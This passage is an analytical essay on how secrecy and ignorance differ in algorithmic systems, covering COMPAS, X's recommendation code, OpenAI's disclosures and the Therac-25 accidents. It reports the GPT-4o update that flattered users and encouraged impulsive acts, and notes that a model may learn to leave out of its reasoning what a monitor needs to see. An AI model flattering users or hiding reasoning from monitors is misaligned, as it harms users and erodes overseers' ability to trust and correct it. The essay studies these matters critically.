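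These warnings suit a tool that nobody can explain, whereas Northpointe could have explained COMPAS. The justices knew the formula was a trade secret but treated it as something hard to understand. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem", and quoted another judge on the complexities that generalist judges now face. The court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. Loomis thought COMPAS counted a defendant's sex as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with men and women with women. The court ruled on his objection without finding out who was right, although one Northpointe employee could probably have told it.

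The formula does not seem difficult. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reproduces the company's description of the score for violent crime, which is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and three subscales covering past violence, work and education, and past failures to comply with supervision. The company printed the letter *w* in place of each weight.

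COMPAS also seems to do nothing that a simple formula could not. A model using only two facts matched its accuracy, and Farid called that model "the kind of thing you teach undergrads", according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). For the same study, Dressel and Farid recruited people online and showed them seven facts about each real defendant in a set. When the researchers pooled each group's answers, the untrained participants were correct for 67 per cent of defendants and COMPAS for 65.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

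Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, replied that the study was wrong to say the risk model used 137 inputs. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those items measure a defendant's needs, and the risk assessment has "six inputs only". The correction is fair, but it does little to justify secrecy, because a court can understand a formula with six inputs.

The secrecy of the COMPAS formula harmed a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez, whom a parole board refused to release after someone had miscalculated his score. He found the mistake on his form, but he could not show that it had changed the score, because he did not have the formula. Such mistakes may be common. The subscales in the violence score draw on 26 questions, and the two ages bring the number of entries to 28. If clerks enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about a quarter of defendants (1 − 0.99²⁸)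 will have at least one error in their score. Rost points out that there is no systematic way to report or investigate errors in sentencing tools.

Secrecy also misled critics of COMPAS. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that Black defendants got higher scores even after it allowed for criminal record and for age, which it sorted into three broad bands. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores against age and found that the lowest scores at each age followed a curve, which contradicts both ProPublica's assumption about age and the company's own documentation. They think the scores depend at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal record, but admit that only the tool's designers can confirm this.

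The fitting remedy was to give the formula to Loomis's lawyers, under a confidentiality order if necessary. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the EU's highest court later required something similar when a company claims secrecy. The missing Wisconsin study required a different remedy, because nobody was hiding the result. The Wisconsin court could have told judges to stop using the scores until the state did the study, but it only required a warning that the study did not exist.

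The court's best defence is that the score made little difference. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without it, and Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history that the report listed. The justices also worried that judges without such tools rely on intuition. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, give that worry some support. They repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment with much the same result, but statistical tools outperformed people in three other datasets. In one, where participants had fuller information, as a judge might, the half of offenders rated riskiest by a tool called LSI-R contained 74 per cent of those who later returned to prison, compared with 58 per cent for the half that participants rated riskiest.

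That is a good argument for using a statistical tool, but not for keeping its formula secret. Rudin and her co-authors accept that protecting intellectual property normally encourages research, but say that academics in this field have built equally accurate models and given them away.

### Published code mistaken for an explanation

People can also assume that a system is hard to understand only because its owner is hiding the code. When Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, it suggested that outsiders could use the code to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

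They could not. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the central calculation is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Each *p* is a trained model's estimate of how likely a user is to do something with a post, such as like it or reply to it, and each *w* is the value X places on that action. In 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If a like is worth 1, a post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37, so it would rank above a post with a 30 per cent chance of a like and no chance of a reply.

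This helps to explain why posts that provoke replies do well, but not why the model gave this user a 1 per cent chance of replying. That estimate depends on patterns the model learned from past behaviour. X withheld the trained models, and Narayanan thinks it had to, because releasing them would violate users' privacy.

The code was also a poor guide to effects. It multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological one and found that a paid badge did not affect an account's visibility. X may have changed the system between the release and the study, but researchers still had to observe the feed to learn what the rule did.

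Later releases moved more of the ranking into a neural network. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the January 2026 version used an architecture taken from the language model Grok-1. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who thinks such decisions are moving beyond what even X's engineers understand.

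X also withheld much that it did know. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code in the 2025 release. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code. In 13 places, the working system depended on something X left out, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. In some cases the auditors could see only that the code called another service, and in others they found only a name.

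X could fill these gaps, but that would not always provide an explanation. If it published a missing threshold, readers would know exactly what the filter does. Readers given Grok's weights and prompts could run the model but would still struggle to say why it labelled a particular post as spam.

X published its working ranking weights and visibility filters on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the codebase was roughly ten to fifteen times larger than before. X also announced a tool that can show users whether it has limited the reach of their posts. Someone who suspects that X is hiding her posts will probably get more from that tool than from the code.

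X wasted effort by publishing code while cutting researchers' access to data. Around the time of the 2023 release, it raised the price of the data researchers use to study the feed to $500,000 a year, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Users wasted effort too. After the January 2026 release, one post advising users how to get promoted by the algorithm drew more than 350,000 views, although Thickstun said nobody could draw such conclusions from the code.

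A better remedy would be to publish the settings, which X can do without publishing the code, and to allow access to data and experiments on the live feed. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request non-public data about the largest platforms.

In X's defence, no other major social network has published as much, and readers can determine from the code whether a particular rule exists. In 2023, some users claimed that Twitter was demoting posts about the war in Ukraine, but the NYU centre's writer read the code and found that the claim was wrong. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published, as Bekavac and Mayer note, but a false release would be risky because X has so many former employees who could expose it.

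### Commercial secrecy presented as security

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data, computing power and training method. The company gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

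Because OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list, readers could not tell which reason applied to which item. A detailed training method might help a hostile group build a dangerous model. The figure for total computing power seems much harder to misuse, and it mainly interests competitors and regulators. When the EU later set its systemic-risk threshold at 10²⁵ operations, outsiders could only estimate that GPT-4 had used about twice that. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained to The Verge that people could not judge where the model would fail without knowing what had gone into it.

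In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the raw text for signs of misconduct. The last reason is serious, because a model trained to keep its reasoning presentable may learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. The raw text therefore has to stay uncensored and may be unfit for customers, but this does not justify withholding it from an auditor. Hiding the text also means that developers who build on the model pay for reasoning they cannot read.

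OpenAI's commercial reason for hiding its models' reasoning became clearer in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, R1, which showed its reasoning. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, said that showing all of the reasoning would let competitors train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI soon began to show fuller summaries. Its safety reasons had not changed in those few months, so competition had probably done much to limit what users saw.

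Companies still fail to separate commercial reasons for withholding information from security reasons. In January 2026, Engadget reports, X withheld its ranking weights "for security reasons", although it had published an earlier set in 2023 and would publish the current ones in August. Unless X made the system harder to manipulate before then, the security reason cannot have been strong. That autumn, Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could accelerate other AI developers, which could mean either a commercial loss or a danger.

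The companies can reasonably reply that one disclosure can cause both kinds of harm. A thief who copies a model's weights takes the company's most valuable asset and can also remove the safeguards. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who stole files about the company's AI computing systems, of both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, an offence that involves benefiting a foreign government. The next month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train models on Claude's answers. It argued that the resulting models might lack Claude's protections against misuse. Anthropic's commercial interest in this argument does not make it wrong.

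A developer should therefore be free to give both reasons, as long as it gives them separately for each fact. The two reasons also stop applying at different times. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, the model's size was probably of little use to a rival. A method for getting dangerous biological advice out of a model may remain a risk for much longer, especially if it works on newer models.

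### No finding taken for no risk

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

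The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI treated the good results as sufficient, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in this update, although researchers had published tests for it by 2023. It could have found the problem without understanding the mechanism, by running a suitable test or by delaying the release while somebody looked into what was bothering the testers. Afterwards, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the other results were good.

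People can make the same mistake after a real search. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave a patient in Tyler, Texas, a massive overdose in March 1986. The manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April, and four days later the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out that the fault, which the engineers had typed too slowly to trigger, appeared only when somebody corrected the settings very quickly, as an experienced operator would.

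The people who made these decisions could say that every product has untested faults, and that nothing would reach the public if doubt were enough to stop it. OpenAI had favourable figures and only a vague feeling from testers against them, and the hospital had cancer patients waiting for treatment. The strength of this defence depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days, so a small, closely watched release might have been a reasonable way to settle the testers' doubts. A dose of radiation is irreversible, so after an unexplained injury the machine should have stayed out of use until someone had found the cause.

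### Does secrecy create ignorance?

These diagnoses assume that one can tell a withheld fact from an unknown one. A critic could object that withholding some facts often keeps others unknown. If a company keeps its system secret, outsiders cannot study it, and some facts that they would have discovered remain unknown to everyone, including the company.

There is good evidence that restricting access to a system can also keep people from understanding it. Northpointe may never have looked for the effects that Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct from court records. The price X set for its data stopped studies that might have shown its own engineers how its feed affects people, and Narayanan adds that the company had dismissed its algorithmic transparency team. Interpretability researchers outside the big laboratories work mostly on open models because they lack access to the best closed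 ones, which probably slows the search for methods that would work on both.

Companies may also prefer not to know. The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues in *The Unknowers* (2019) that powerful institutions cultivate ignorance because it helps them deny responsibility. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang found the same inclination in individuals in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew their own payments but had to click a button, which was free, to see the stranger's. Forty-four per cent did not click. Among participants whose payments were the same as in the first version, the share who chose the equal split was about half as large.

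These were students playing for a few dollars, whereas a company has lawyers and much more to lose. Badly designed disclosure rules can make it profitable for a company not to learn about its product's risks. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Suppose a test costs €200,000. There is a 70 per cent chance of a good result, which would earn the developer €1 million. A bad result would cost it €4 million if customers heard about it. If the developer may withhold a bad result, the test is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.2 = €0.5 million on average, so it runs the test. If it must publish any result, the test is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 = −€0.7 million, so the developer is better off not testing.

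Cofone and Strandburg, by contrast, expect disclosure duties to encourage measurement. Such duties could plausibly encourage or discourage it, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how the duty is worded. Companies have a reason to avoid testing if they must disclose only the results they already have, and requiring the test removes that reason.

The objection therefore refines the distinction but does not refute it. Someone still has to do the measuring, whatever caused the ignorance. But the cause matters when a court decides who should pay for the measurement or who is to blame for its absence. The court should ask whether anyone knows the fact and, if nobody does, why not and who could have found out.

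In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can count as knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was very probably true and have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that cancelled a safety test because its staff expected a bad result might meet this standard. A developer that never thought of the test would not, nor would one that could not explain a model's answer because no method for doing so exists.

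The boundary is less clear for the mechanisms inside large models. A company can't be wilfully blind to mechanisms that nobody can yet understand, but it can spend very little on trying to understand them, or refuse to let outsiders try. Courts would find it hard to call that a deliberate step, since a company always has other uses for its money. A legislature could address the problem more directly by requiring developers to fund some of the research or give independent researchers secure access to their models.
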